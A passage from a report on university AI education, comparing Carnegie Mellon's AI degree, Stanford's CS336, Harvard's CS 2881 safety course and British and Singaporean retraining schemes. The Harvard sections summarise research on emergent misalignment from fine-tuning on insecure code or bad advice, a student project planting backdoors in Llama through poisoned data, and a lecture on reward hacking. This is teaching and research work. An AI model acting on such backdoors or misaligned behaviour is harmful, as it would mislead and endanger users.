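The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the transcripts. Two coders checked the summaries against randomly chosen minutes of conversation, and one of the researchers read every transcript. The researchers admit they can't rule out invented details. They also describe most opinions as those of "many" or "some" experts, so the report is a better guide to what people argued than to how many agreed.

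Many participants thought that an AI degree must include linear algebra, calculus, probability, statistics and discrete mathematics, but they disagreed about how to teach these subjects. Some wanted traditional, rigorous courses early on, similar to Carnegie Mellon's. Others, especially at colleges that emphasise applied learning, feared that a year or more of theory would drive away promising students before they had tried any AI.

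Their alternative was a single "Math for AI" course. One university already has one, which replaces many of the proofs with programming exercises. Students learn what an eigenvector is for and then use a Python package to compute it. One participant complained that at their own institution "there's no computer in linear algebra". A course like this would probably keep more students, but it relies more on software and less on derivation, so it gives up some of the depth that Simmons is counting on.

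The experts also called for a required foundational AI course for every computing student. One argued that waiting until the third or fourth year is "too late because AI motivates them". Many said their departments were already moving towards a requirement, but they differed on its form. Some preferred a first-year course in AI literacy, and others wanted AI assignments in existing programming courses.

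Cowit and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of large computing departments. Of the 56 that replied, 60% did not require an AI course, and 95% named a shortage of teaching staff as the main obstacle to offering more AI courses.

People disagreed more sharply over whether AI should be a separate major at all. Opponents said its graduates would be a "jack of all trades... master of none", and that employers prefer a solid computer science degree. Supporters cited national competitiveness. One dean admitted that the college had resisted AI programmes until it found that it had a hundred fewer new computer science students. That drop in enrolment is not evidence that AI needs its own degree, though a degree created in response to it could still be good.

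Teachers who accept the AI major still disagree about what it should cover. One vowed to "fight till the end" for symbolic AI, and Carnegie Mellon has kept it in its degree. ACM's *AI Version Gamma* (2023), a draft of the AI section in the standard American curriculum guidelines, slightly reduced coverage of symbolic methods to make room for neural networks, but kept them because they can do things other methods can't.

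### What to teach when AI writes the code

The American consultation took most programming courses as given. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a white paper, came out of two workshops in Singapore that started from the question of what such courses are for once AI can write routine code. The National University of Singapore (NUS) and Google ran both workshops. In November 2025, 30 academics and industry practitioners from four continents spent three days sorting the existing curriculum and sketching a new one. In January 2026, 60 students and recent graduates, about half of them from institutions in Singapore, spent a day discussing many of the same questions.

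| Workshop | Keep | Reduce | Add or expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers and practitioners | algorithms, data structures, mathematics, abstraction, breaking problems into parts | syntax drills, memorising libraries, routine coding | precise specifications, checking AI-written code, large projects, ethics and law from the first year |
| Students and recent graduates | basic maths, algorithms, debugging, operating systems, networking | memorising syntax | writing specifications, reviewing code, finding unusual failures, real-world projects, AI ethics |

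The two groups agreed on a great deal, including that students should still learn theory, because they will need it to tell whether a program written by AI is correct. The teachers suggested giving beginners a finished program and asking them to work out what it was meant to do. They also warned against pushing everyone into machine learning in the first two years, since its techniques change quickly.

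"Checking" can mean anything from reading the code to proving mathematically that it meets its specification, and the white paper acknowledges that neither workshop settled which kind graduates need. It presents proof as a lasting human advantage because machines can't yet prove their code correct. That argument is already out of date, since AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check. Deciding what a program should do is a safer basis for a course.

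For ethics and skills in working with AI, the teachers proposed scattering small exercises, which they called breadcrumbs, through a university's existing courses. A lecturer can add a breadcrumb to an assignment without committee approval, so this is even quicker than creating an elective. But a busy lecturer can just as easily leave it out.

Teachers also disagree about when to let beginners use AI. The Singapore group wanted AI tools in courses from the start, so that first-year students could take on bigger projects. Many of the Americans would ban the tools in introductory programming and encourage their use later. Carnegie Mellon does not let students use generative AI to produce submissions for AI & Machine Learning I, where exams count for 55% of the grade.

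The best evidence in the white paper supports some caution. It cites a randomised trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave students unrestricted access to GPT-4, an older model. The students' practice scores rose by 48%, but their exam scores, without the model, were 17% lower. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Participants in another workshop, reported in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), concluded that AI most helps people who already understand the material. If so, early access could widen the gap between students who arrive with good mathematics and those who don't.

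None of the Singapore proposals has been through a trial. The participants chose to come, so they were probably more interested in AI than most teachers. Google co-organised the workshop and sells one of the coding tools that the new courses would use, so it is notable that the workshop still favoured more theory and less training on particular tools.

### What became of the graduates

Carnegie Mellon does not appear to publish separate results for its AI majors. According to the admissions page, 97% of the class of 2023 had a job or were in graduate school six months after graduation, and the average salary was $147,250. It is unclear from the page whether these figures cover only the AI majors or the whole school. Blake attributes the 97% to the School of Computer Science as a whole and writes that the AI degree's record is close to it.

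The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Spice reported on the first two AI graduates, both from 2020. Ojha went to Nuro, and Alexander Litzenberger founded Agot.ai, a company that used cameras to track restaurant orders and add up the bill. Litzenberger had already hired another AI major as an intern.

Even separate figures for AI majors wouldn't show that the mathematical core was responsible for their job outcomes. Carnegie Mellon is very selective, and its students would probably have found good jobs with an ordinary computer science degree. A fairer test would compare similar students from theory-heavy and tool-heavy courses five or ten years later. The Texas results on newer course content come closest, but they don't separate theory from tools. The class of 2023 also found its first jobs before AI agents took over much routine programming, so its salaries are a poor guide for someone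 choosing the degree in 2026.

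## Stanford and Harvard courses on current models, rewritten each year

Carnegie Mellon adds new material to an AI degree whose core changes little. Stanford and Harvard each have a course based on current language models, which its lecturers revise every year. Students in Stanford's CS336 build a language model from scratch. In CS 2881, Harvard's first AI safety course, students repeat recent safety experiments and then design their own.

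| | CS336 (Stanford) | CS 2881 (Harvard) |
|---|---|---|
| Years | spring 2024, 2025 and 2026 | autumn 2025 and 2026 |
| Lecturers | Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto | Boaz Barak |
| Prerequisites | fluent Python, experience with deep learning and GPUs, calculus, linear algebra, probability | proofs, probability, information theory, basic machine learning, Python |
| Assignments | five large programming assignments | an entrance homework, a mini-project and a final project |
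| AI tools | allowed for questions, banned for solving assignments | encouraged |

### Three years of CS336

Stanford warns students that they will write at least ten times as much code in CS336 as in other AI classes. The course has had 19 sessions each year:

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's design and basic tools | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Chips, and splitting work between them | 4 | 4 | 4 |
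| Scaling laws (predicting how a larger model will perform) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inference (running the finished model) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Collecting and cleaning data | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alignment and other late training | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Models that handle images as well as text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guest lectures | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the first year, Liang and Hashimoto dropped two lectures on data and added one on inference and a third on alignment. The other 15 staff lectures kept their subjects. In 2026 they kept 13 of the 17, broadened three and replaced one. The broadened lectures now also cover alternatives to the attention mechanism, Google's TPU chips, and "mid-training", a stage between a model's main training and its final adjustment. The guest speakers were new each year.

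The last assignment in Stanford's course changed a great deal in 2025. In the 2024 syllabus, students wrote examples of instructions with good answers, then trained the model on people's preferences between answers. In the 2025 syllabus, they trained a model to reason through maths problems, as OpenAI and DeepSeek had recently begun to do, and the work on preferences became optional. The published outlines of all five assignments for 2026 are identical to those for 2025, though the handouts may have changed.

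CS336 is therefore not entirely rewritten each year. The ten lectures on design, chips and scaling laws have covered nearly the same topics for three years. Liang and Hashimoto have their own stable core, mostly engineering, and do most of their revising in the second half of the course.

### Teaching a small model to reason

The course's fifth assignment is close to current research. In Stanford's handout, students start with Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and measure how many maths problems it solves without further training. They then try three ways of improving it.

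1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model released in January 2025. The loss is the same as in logistic regression.
2. **Expert iteration.** The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. The model then trains on its own correct solutions, and the cycle repeats.
3. **Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO).** The model again writes a group of solutions, but this time it also learns from the wrong ones.

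In GRPO, each solution earns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then works out how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the words in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

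If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A student who trains on problems that are too hard or too easy will find this out from a flat graph, after paying for the computing.

DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO in 2024, and Stanford's students were implementing it about a year later. The safety work is in the optional part, where Stanford supplies four sets of test questions, including SimpleSafetyTests, which contains dangerous requests that a model should refuse. A student can therefore complete the required assignments without testing whether a model is safe.

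### Harvard's entrance homework

Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, made applicants do an experiment before he admitted them. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (Windows on Theory, 20 July 2025), he set a "Homework Zero" due on 4 August and offered to refund up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs.

The task was to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, a finding from early 2025. Vu (2026) summarises the original experiment in *Post-training (cont'd)*, slides for another course on frontier AI. Researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-4 to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then produced text that was hostile to humans, gave harmful advice and praised Nazis, although the training data was only about code. Barak told applicants to follow later work by Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect in models small enough for a student to train cheaply.

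An experiment of this kind has three steps. First, the student asks a small open model a list of ordinary questions and saves the answers. Next, the student fine-tunes the model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong medical advice. Then the student asks the original questions again, has another model grade both sets of answers, and compares how many are harmful. The first set is needed because small models give some strange answers even without this fine-tuning. A careful student will also read some of the answers, in case the grading model has marked nonsense as harmful.

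Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, describes the later assignments in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. For the mini-project, students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a small twist, such as trying it on a different model. For the final project, students had to produce a research paper of five to ten pages and a poster, and most worked in groups of two to four. In most weeks, a group of volunteers also presented a short experiment related to the lecture. They received no credit for these experiments, but Rinberg thinks future volunteers should.

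Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) displays 19 final projects. One group studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It fine-tuned 175 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16 proportions of poisoned data, and found that the backdoor worked half the time when 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Another group repeated an Anthropic experiment on whether a model can detect a concept that researchers insert into its internal workings. A small Llama model named the concept 20% of the time, but slight changes to the prompt could disrupt the result.

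Rinberg thinks universities are well suited to this kind of checking, because many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked". The work is also easy to grade, since the grader can compare the student's graph with the published one. The twist stops students from just running a coding agent on the original researchers' code, though Rinberg expects that better AI tools might eventually make the twist too easy as well.

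Harvard and Stanford have nearly opposite rules on AI coding tools, and both make sense. Stanford's students are there to learn to write the code, so Liang and Hashimoto even advise them to switch off AI autocomplete. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) uses code to run experiments, and it tells students to expect more ambitious assignments because they have AI to help.

### The second year of CS 2881

The first year had 13 lectures. Windows on Theory (2026) has notes from the first six of the second year, and five of them return to subjects from 2025:

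| 2026 lecture | Place in 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1 | |
| 2. Cyber capabilities | none | new subject |
| 3. Training language models | 2 | added inference |
| 4. AI that improves itself | 6 | added forecasts of AI's progress |
| 5. Economics | 9 | new speakers |
| 6. Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | 8 | added grading |

The 2025 lecture most similar to the cyber lecture was about protecting models from attackers, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic was a guest speaker at both. The fourth lecture in 2025 covered written rules for models' behaviour, and the fifth covered companies' content policies. Neither topic was among the first six lectures in 2026, though Barak could still have taught them later in the term.

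The subjects covered in CS 2881 changed about as little as those in CS336, but the readings and speakers changed more. Only one of the six guest speakers in those lectures, Carlini, was on the 2025 schedule. A student in the first year wrote that Barak assigned papers published the same week.

### What the revisions depend on

The first requirement is a lecturer who already follows the research. This fits Biasi and Ma's finding that instructors explain far more of the variation in course content than universities do. Barak works on alignment at OpenAI, so he would have to read much of the material anyway. He also posted a *Call for suggestions* before the first term, asking strangers for help.

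Harvard's rules probably helped too. The course's official title is "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", which suggests Barak used a general heading for topics courses instead of seeking approval for a new course. At Stanford, Liang and Hashimoto could change their plans very late. In March, while applications were open, the draft timetable for 2026 had four lectures on data and none on inference, although it may have been a placeholder copied from 2024. Teaching began on 30 March with a different timetable.

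Guest lecturers can present new work before the regular lecturer has mastered it. In 2025, Junyang Lin, from the team that made Qwen, spoke to Stanford's students six days after they received the Qwen assignment. But guests can make a course incoherent if each gives a standard talk. Barak (2025) explains in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he taught many of the lectures himself to avoid this.

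Both courses post lectures on YouTube, and Stanford also publishes its assignment code, so people elsewhere can use the material. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapts Stanford's reasoning assignment with permission, going straight from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO. NYU's lecturer got a tested assignment on a recent method with much less work than writing one would have taken. A grantmaker who replied to Rinberg's post said they might be able to help with administrative costs for universities that want to run a version of the Harvard course.

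### Paying for the computing

Liang and Hashimoto rely on sponsors for computing. Together AI, a cloud company, donated it for CS336 in 2024 and 2025, and its competitor Modal did so in 2026. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) thanks Thinking Machines, an AI company, for letting students use its fine-tuning service.

People who follow CS336 at home have to rent their own chips. In June 2025, Stanford listed prices of about $2 to $3.30 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. In March 2026, it listed the newer, faster B200 at about $5 to $7.50 an hour, with a lower rate for work the supplier may interrupt. One supplier, Modal, gives users $30 of free computing a month, enough for just under five hours on a B200. Stanford advises debugging code on an ordinary processor before renting a chip.

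Harvard's experiments were cheap by comparison. Barak offered each group about $50 for the mini-project and $500 for the final project, and Rinberg reports that most students used much less. Even if all 19 groups had claimed the full $500, the final projects would have cost $9,500. Many universities could afford that, so computing costs probably don't stop them from teaching AI safety. Training models from scratch costs more, but American lecturers without a sponsor may be able to get support from the National AI Research Resource pilot, a government scheme that opened to classroom projects in 2024.

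### A whole course or a single week

Most students who hear about AI safety at university will hear about it in a general course. One such course, at the University of Texas at Austin, is open to undergraduates in any subject and has no prerequisites. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025), which shares the course's name, describes its 14 weekly modules. "AI Alignment and Existential Threats" is the thirteenth, after modules on bias, misinformation and the effects of AI on work. None of the five homework assignments is about alignment, though students can choose a related risk for their final ethics project.

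A week is long enough to explain why some researchers worry, but not to teach anyone to run an evaluation. Stanford's CS224G, where teams build AI products, covers even more in a single class on its 2026 timetable: bias, privacy, misinformation, safety training, adversarial testing, regulation and the debate over open models. Students must also write a safety assessment of their own product, though.

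The Texas course reaches more people than Harvard's. Xu and colleagues report that 206 students finished it and only seven withdrew. The university also revises it differently. The first version, in 2023, was a series of guest lectures that students found disjointed, so the university cut the recordings into short videos and added a weekly live discussion with one professor. This made the course more coherent and easier to repeat, but the videos will go out of date unless someone records new ones.

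A whole course can also be built on material that doesn't change with each new model. Penn's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* treats training on human preferences partly as a voting problem, since people may disagree about which answer the model should learn to prefer. Its readings include a 1955 paper on combining people's welfare and a proof of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. That material will last at least as long as Carnegie Mellon's core. UMass' *CS 690S* (2026) is another full course on alignment, with more emphasis on modern machine-learning methods.

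AI governance is harder to fit into one department. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, complain that engineering students learn to build AI, social scientists to assess it and lawyers to regulate it, with little contact between them. Their proposed semester would teach all three groups how AI systems work and then sort failures into five kinds:

- data that misrepresents the world
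- goals that leave out what the designer really wanted
- behaviour that breaks down in new situations
- misuse or misunderstanding by people
- weak oversight

The proposal also covers European and Chinese rules. Weuts and colleagues divide the course into modules and call for regular updates to keep up with changes in technology and regulation. The course is still a plan, with no student results to judge it by. Stanford already teaches an AI governance course to law students and others together. The law students write a research paper of at least 25 pages and may use AI if they explain how, but they get a failing grade if the paper contains a single hallucination.

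### Few places and busy teachers

Harvard received 274 interest forms for its first safety course, and about 65 students took it. Barak limited the numbers to protect class discussion and save computing power. Stanford also makes students apply for CS336 because of the computing power it needs. Anyone can watch the lectures, but viewers don't get grades, project partners or help working out why a training run failed.

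Even the students who got in wanted more help. In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), they rated the course 4.43 out of 5 overall, above the department average of 3.99, but rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below average. One student wrote that a single teaching fellow did most of the work. Rinberg also stresses how much of his time the course took. He doubts that it would have gone as well with only undergraduates, who might have needed clearer instructions.

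Constant revision caused some of the trouble. Although some students praised the up-to-date readings, others complained that topics and readings changed less than a week before class. The final project was missing from the syllabus at the start of term, and students had only about a month to do it. Rinberg expects repeating the course to take less work now that the structure exists. Barak could also set the project deadlines in advance and leave only the readings open to change, which would keep most of the benefit of revising the course.

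### Company influence

Eight of the ten guest speakers on Harvard's 2025 schedule worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, four of them for OpenAI. The other two came from Redwood Research and Apollo Research, which specialise in AI safety. On the course page, Barak declared his own job at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest and wrote that he would count it a success if graduates went to work for OpenAI's competitors. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI. A reader replied that other safety programmes do well with cold emails.

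One student wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel" and left too little time to challenge the speakers. The same student thought that putting nearly every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. But 27 of the 29 students who answered said they felt comfortable expressing controversial views. Even a class that is comfortable with controversy can overlook some questions, such as whether companies should be building these systems at all.

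The second year's speakers were more varied and included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI. Donated computing is a smaller worry, since a student who learns on Modal's machines can switch to another supplier in an afternoon. UC San Diego tells students that its sponsor has no influence on grades or content.

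### What students did afterwards

Of the 32 students who answered a question about their plans, 18 said the Harvard course had affected their future studies or job "quite a bit" or "very much so". That is encouraging, but the other half of the class didn't answer, and students who liked the course may have been more likely to reply. Students who spent part of their summer on homework to get into the course were also probably already interested in AI safety. Some told Rinberg that the course had confirmed their interests more than changed them.

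Neither university appears to have published what its students went on to do. Rinberg counted 11 posts by students on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, and employers can at least read those. Harvard could learn more from its admissions records. Barak's team scored Homework Zero and turned people away, so it could compare applicants who just got in with those who just missed, and count how many in each group were working on AI safety two years later.

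## Retraining graduates of other subjects in the United Kingdom and Singapore

Conversion courses retrain graduates of other subjects as AI or data specialists. They are for people who can't yet program and don't know any machine learning, unlike the students Stanford and Harvard choose. England has run these courses on a large scale since 2020, mostly as one-year master's degrees. Singapore's AI Apprenticeship Programme is far smaller. It pays about 50 people a year to study for a few months and then build an AI system for a client. Apprentices are expected to know the basics when they arrive.

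### How England set up its courses

The British government announced the scheme in 2019, and the Office for Students, which regulates English universities, distributed the money from April 2020. Mellors-Bourne (2024), who evaluated the first three years for the regulator, says the courses were meant to add 2,500 skilled people to the British AI and data science workforce by autumn 2023, make that workforce more diverse, and produce evidence on how well conversion courses work for mature students. The first phase cost £13.5 million. Universities got £3.5 million to develop courses, and the other £10 million was for 1,000 scholarships of £10,000 each, mainly for women, Black students and disabled students.

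Twenty-eight universities took part and offered 37 courses, more than 30 of them new. All but two had students by January 2021, nine months after the funding began, which is half the University of Kansas's average. The English universities had a head start because they had to plan their courses to bid for the money. But project leaders told Mellors-Bourne that this was faster than they were used to, and that some universities had loosened their approval process because they expected the pandemic to send graduates back to study. Universities seem able to cut much of the usual approval time when they expect high enrolment.

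### What the courses teach

Students without a computing background on Keele University's master's in AI and data science spend the first six weeks in a separate group, with more intensive teaching in the fundamentals, then join the others. About half of Keele's 130 students went on an industrial placement, and students could also consult for a local business. At most of the 28 universities, the full-time course lasts a year and ends with a project and dissertation. Graduates mention learning Python, databases, applied statistics and machine learning.

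A one-year course is short for someone starting from nothing. One student had to learn both Python and the database language SQL in a six-week module with one or two lectures a week. Two months into the course, one in five of the students from other subjects doubted that they would finish. Students found the maths easier than they had feared, but programming was about as hard as they had expected.

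Universities revised the courses quickly in response to complaints. After the first year, for example, Bradford delayed its practical sessions until week five so that beginners could catch up first. Complaints about content were harder to resolve. Some graduates said they had learned theory with little practice, or had never used common industry tools such as Docker. Researchers have found similar gaps between British courses and job adverts.

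### Who enrolled

The figures for the last two years come from the Office for Students' *AI and data science postgraduate conversion course scholarship programme* (2026), an interim evaluation of the second phase.

| Year of entry | Target | Enrolled | Living in the UK before the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 605 | 1,393 | 56% |
| 2021–22 | 835 | 2,555 | 30% |
| 2022–23 | 1,060 | 3,656 | 14% |
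| 2023–24 | 4,200 | 4,250 (three universities missing) | 34% |
| 2024–25 | 4,200 | 4,460 | not yet available |

Enrolment in the first phase was three times the target, thanks to international students. Hull's course went from 31 students in its first year to over 600 in its third. Mellors-Bourne estimates that the universities earned about £100 million in fees, or roughly £13,000 a student.

The government's original target was for workers in Britain, but only about 2,100 of the first 7,604 students came from the UK. Even if all of them had graduated and found AI jobs, the scheme would have needed several hundred international graduates to stay to meet the target. Many may have stayed, but nobody has counted them. The Office for Students says the programme exceeded its target of delivering 2,500 graduates into the workforce, but the figures it cites are for enrolments and expected graduates.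 Mellors-Bourne says he couldn't measure entry into the workforce in time.

It is also uncertain how many of these students the scheme added. The number of UK residents starting any AI or data science master's rose from 1,220 to 3,030 in the scheme's first year, and 780 of them were on its courses. About 2,250 were on other courses, so enrolment nearly doubled outside the scheme too. For the following year, Mellors-Bourne credits the scheme with 87% of the growth in all such students, but he divided the total number on its courses (2,555) by the national increase (2,940). The number on its courses rose by 1,162, or about 40% of the national increase.

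Completion figures exist only for about 1,100 early students. At least 850 had finished within 14 months, about 45 had withdrawn and another 45 had failed. Most of the rest had deferred or were resitting. Mellors-Bourne expects about 90% of the whole group to finish within two years. Some course leaders told him that students from other subjects did as well as those with computing degrees.

### What the scholarships changed

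For 2023–24, the regulator compared students on the scheme with students on similar master's courses outside it. "Unrelated" here means anything from history to biology, but not engineering, physics or maths.

| | Scholarship students | Other students on the scheme | Students on comparison courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% | 36% | 33% |
| Disabled | 31% | 6% | 6% |
| Black (UK residents only) | 37% | 15% | 14% |
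| Unrelated first degree (UK residents only) | 79% | 64% | 37% |

The courses attract people from other subjects with or without a scholarship. In the other three respects, the students who paid for themselves look almost the same as those on ordinary courses, so nearly all of the extra diversity was among the scholarship students.

Some scholarship students would have enrolled anyway. In the first phase, half of the UK scholarship students who answered a survey said they wouldn't have enrolled without the money, compared with a quarter of the international ones. By that measure, the government spent about £20,000 in scholarships for each extra UK student and £40,000 for each extra international one. In the second phase, the government limited scholarships to UK residents.

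### What industry contributed

At the launch in 2020, the government expected up to £24 million in total from public funds, universities and companies, according to FE News' *Up to £24 million to attract new and diverse talent*. The Office for Students' *Apply now new courses in artificial intelligence and data science* advertised paid work placements. For the second phase, the government asked companies to match its spending on scholarships, according to Design Solutions' *23 million to boost skills and diversity in AI jobs*.

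In their final returns, universities reported 12 scholarships funded by industry, down from the 26 they had expected in spring 2024, while the government funded 1,578. If each industry scholarship was worth £10,000, as the government's were, companies gave £120,000 in scholarships. The Office for Students puts all industry support at £5.49 million, down from an earlier figure of £6.7 million, but most of it was in kind, such as mentoring and placements. The universities supplied these figures, and the value of a manager's time is hard to estimate.

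Only about a third of students in the first phase found a placement, paid or unpaid, and in both phases more than half of the graduates surveyed were dissatisfied with their opportunities to work with industry. The pandemic explains some of this in the first phase but not in the second. Most universities cannot find enough placements for a class of several hundred.

### Jobs after the English courses

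The evaluators surveyed graduates in both phases, within a few months of finishing in the first.

| | First phase (265 replies) | Second phase (239 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| New job or job offer | 45% | 29% |
| Started a doctorate | 8% | 12% |
| Stayed in an earlier job | 8% | 13% |
| Still looking | 36% | 46% |
| UK graduates with a new job, offer or doctorate | 73% | 53% |

The drop is large and fits the weaker market for junior staff. Few people chose to reply, so the two groups may also differ in other ways, which makes the size of the drop uncertain. The regulator's interim report calls the second set of results positive without comparing them with the first.

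In the first phase, 88% of graduates with a job said it was directly related to the course, and nearly all of their job titles involved data or AI. Before the course, fewer than one in six students with a job had "data" or "analysis" in their title. This change in job titles is the best evidence that the courses helped people change career, though it comes from two surveys with different respondents.

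### Getting into Singapore's programme

AI Singapore, a national research programme launched in 2017, started its apprenticeships because it couldn't hire enough engineers. It had four and had committed to carrying out 100 AI projects for companies. In AI Singapore's *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP's Growth and Impact*, the creator of the apprenticeships recalls that his first job advert drew over 300 résumés, ten of them from Singaporeans, and that he hired one of the ten. Plenty of Singaporeans were teaching themselves machine learning, but employers wanted experience and a degree in AI. He decided to give them experience by putting them on the 100 projects.

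AI Singapore's *Kickstart Your AI Career with AI Apprenticeship Programme* describes the selection of the nineteenth batch of apprentices. Applicants had to be citizens with a degree, diploma or vocational certificate. In December 2024, they had about five days to explore a dataset and build a complete machine-learning program from it. Markers scored how they processed the data, what they noticed in it, how they developed the model and how well they programmed. Those who passed gave a ten-minute presentation of their work and tackled an unseen case study with one or two other candidates.

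The entry requirements also include packaging a model in Docker and using cloud computing, which some graduates in England said they could not do after a master's degree. In practice, AI Singapore seems to be more flexible. AI Singapore's *The AIAP (and 100E) Experience* describes the taught phase as a shock to many apprentices, because few had learned about Docker or good programming practice before joining.

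The taught phase lasted three months for this batch and covered cleaning data, standard machine-learning methods, neural networks, images, language and deployment. Apprentices do weekly assignments alone and discuss them with mentors. They then spend six months on a project.

### A client project from start to finish

Most apprentices work for outside clients, which have included insurers, shipping firms, health-care companies and government agencies. Others build AI Singapore's own products. *Becoming an AI First Nation* (Liew, 2024) sets out nine steps for a project, which lasted seven months at the time. Liew directs the part of AI Singapore that runs the programme. This example applies his steps to an invented ferry company.

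1. **Understand the problem.** A ferry company wants to know which engines are about to fail. The apprentices read earlier research and ask the company which failures cost it the most.
2. **Understand the data.** They collect sensor readings and repair records, then clean them. They might find that half the fleet recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit.
3. **Choose the inputs.** A single temperature may mean little, so they calculate something more useful, such as how much it has risen in a week.
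4. **Train a baseline.** This is a simple first model whose score the later ones have to beat.
5. **Build and test the pipeline.** The pipeline is the code that turns new sensor readings into predictions. The client tries it on its own systems while the model is still crude, so that connection problems appear early.
6. **Improve the model.** The apprentices study the failures it missed, change the inputs or settings, and test again.
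7. **Run the final tests.** The client tests the pipeline with the finished model, and the apprentices stop changing the code.
8. **Write the documentation.**
9. **Hand over.** They take the client's staff through the code so that the company can run it or develop it further.

Only the fourth and sixth steps are mainly about the model, which is what most courses teach. In GovTech's *Can't find local AI talent?*, an early government account of the programme, Liew stresses that the client must get a minimum viable product (a basic version that works), which is very different from a university project. AI agents can now do much of the programming in the middle steps, but somebody still has to find out which failures matter to the company and whether its staff trust the predictions.

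The method has drawbacks as training. Apprentices learn whatever their client's problem requires, so one may spend six months on images and another on writing prompts for language models. It is also hard to expand, because every project needs a paying client and an experienced engineer to supervise. Liew's slides list a project at S$180,000, with 30% (S$54,000) in cash and 70% in staff time, and the client owns the result. Four projects therefore bring in about as much cash as all 12 of England's industry scholarships.

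### How many apprentices find work

AI Singapore's *The AI Apprenticeship Programme* (2023) says that graduates typically get two or more job offers and that the placement rate is usually above 90%. NUS's *Information Session 2*, an advert from May 2026, says that over 90% of graduates are in AI roles within six months.

Some of those jobs are at AI Singapore. MDDI (2026), the country's digital ministry, told parliament in a written answer on 24 February 2026 that the programme had trained over 400 people since 2018. Over 85% had taken AI engineering roles across the economy, and the remaining 15% had joined AI Singapore. Taken literally, these figures mean every graduate found an AI job. If the advertised 90% includes the jobs at AI Singapore, perhaps 75% of graduates find AI work elsewhere within six months, which is still a good result.

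Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, had asked how many of each recent cohort AI Singapore had hired, and how many of its permanent staff were former apprentices. The next day, MDDI (2026) referred him to the earlier answer, which contains neither figure. AI Singapore has a legitimate reason to hire apprentices, since it created the programme to staff its own projects. But a public body that hires its own trainees can raise its placement rate whenever it likes, so it should report those hires separately from jobs with other employers.

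### Cost, length and speed of revision

| | English conversion courses | AI Apprenticeship Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Length | usually one year full time | six or nine months full time |
| Entry | a degree in almost any subject | a programming test and interview |
| People | at least 16,314 enrolled by 2025 | over 400 trained by February 2026 |
| Money | students pay about £13,000 in fees | apprentices receive about S$4,000 a month |
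| Employers | optional placements, too few for demand | a client for most projects |
| Revision | modules change from year to year | structure changes between batches |

The two phases of the English scheme together cost £29.9 million, according to the Office for Students' *Postgraduate conversion courses in data science and artificial intelligence*, or about £1,800 for each student enrolled. In Singapore, nine months of stipends at the current rate come to S$36,000 (roughly £20,000) for each apprentice, excluding teaching costs. Apprentices pay S$817.50, according to AI Singapore's *What are the financial and contractual obligations of AIAP?*, and AI Singapore and its sponsors pay the rest.

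The English scheme looks more than ten times cheaper in large part because its students bear more of the cost themselves. A student in England pays the fees and living costs, often with a loan, and may give up a year's salary. A Singaporean apprentice gets a stipend and produces something a company wants. The stipend also opens the programme to people who couldn't otherwise afford to stop work, though the entrance test excludes most of them.

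AI Singapore has changed the programme's structure often. It originally planned three months of teaching and six months of project work. By 2024 it had moved to two months of teaching and seven of project work, and in 2025 it returned to the original split. It also introduced separate tracks for different jobs, starting with the fifteenth batch, according to its *AIAP widens Singapore's AI talent pool to fuel inclusive innovation*.

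The published syllabus changed less. The nineteenth batch's topics are identical to those of the previous two batches, despite the extra month. Projects on protecting AI systems from attack, the nearest thing to AI safety on the earlier list, had disappeared. Singapore Institute of Technology's *Become an Industry-Ready AI Practitioner in 6 Months* describes a newer Singaporean scheme with the same design that covers language models and AI agents from the start. At AI Singapore, new technology came in mostly through the client projects.

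A nine-month programme also takes longer than nine months once the wait to start is included. Applications for the nineteenth batch opened in October 2024, training began in May 2025, and the apprentices finished in February 2026. The 16 months from application to job hunting is not much less than for a student in England who applies in the spring and graduates the following autumn.

### What the employment figures can show

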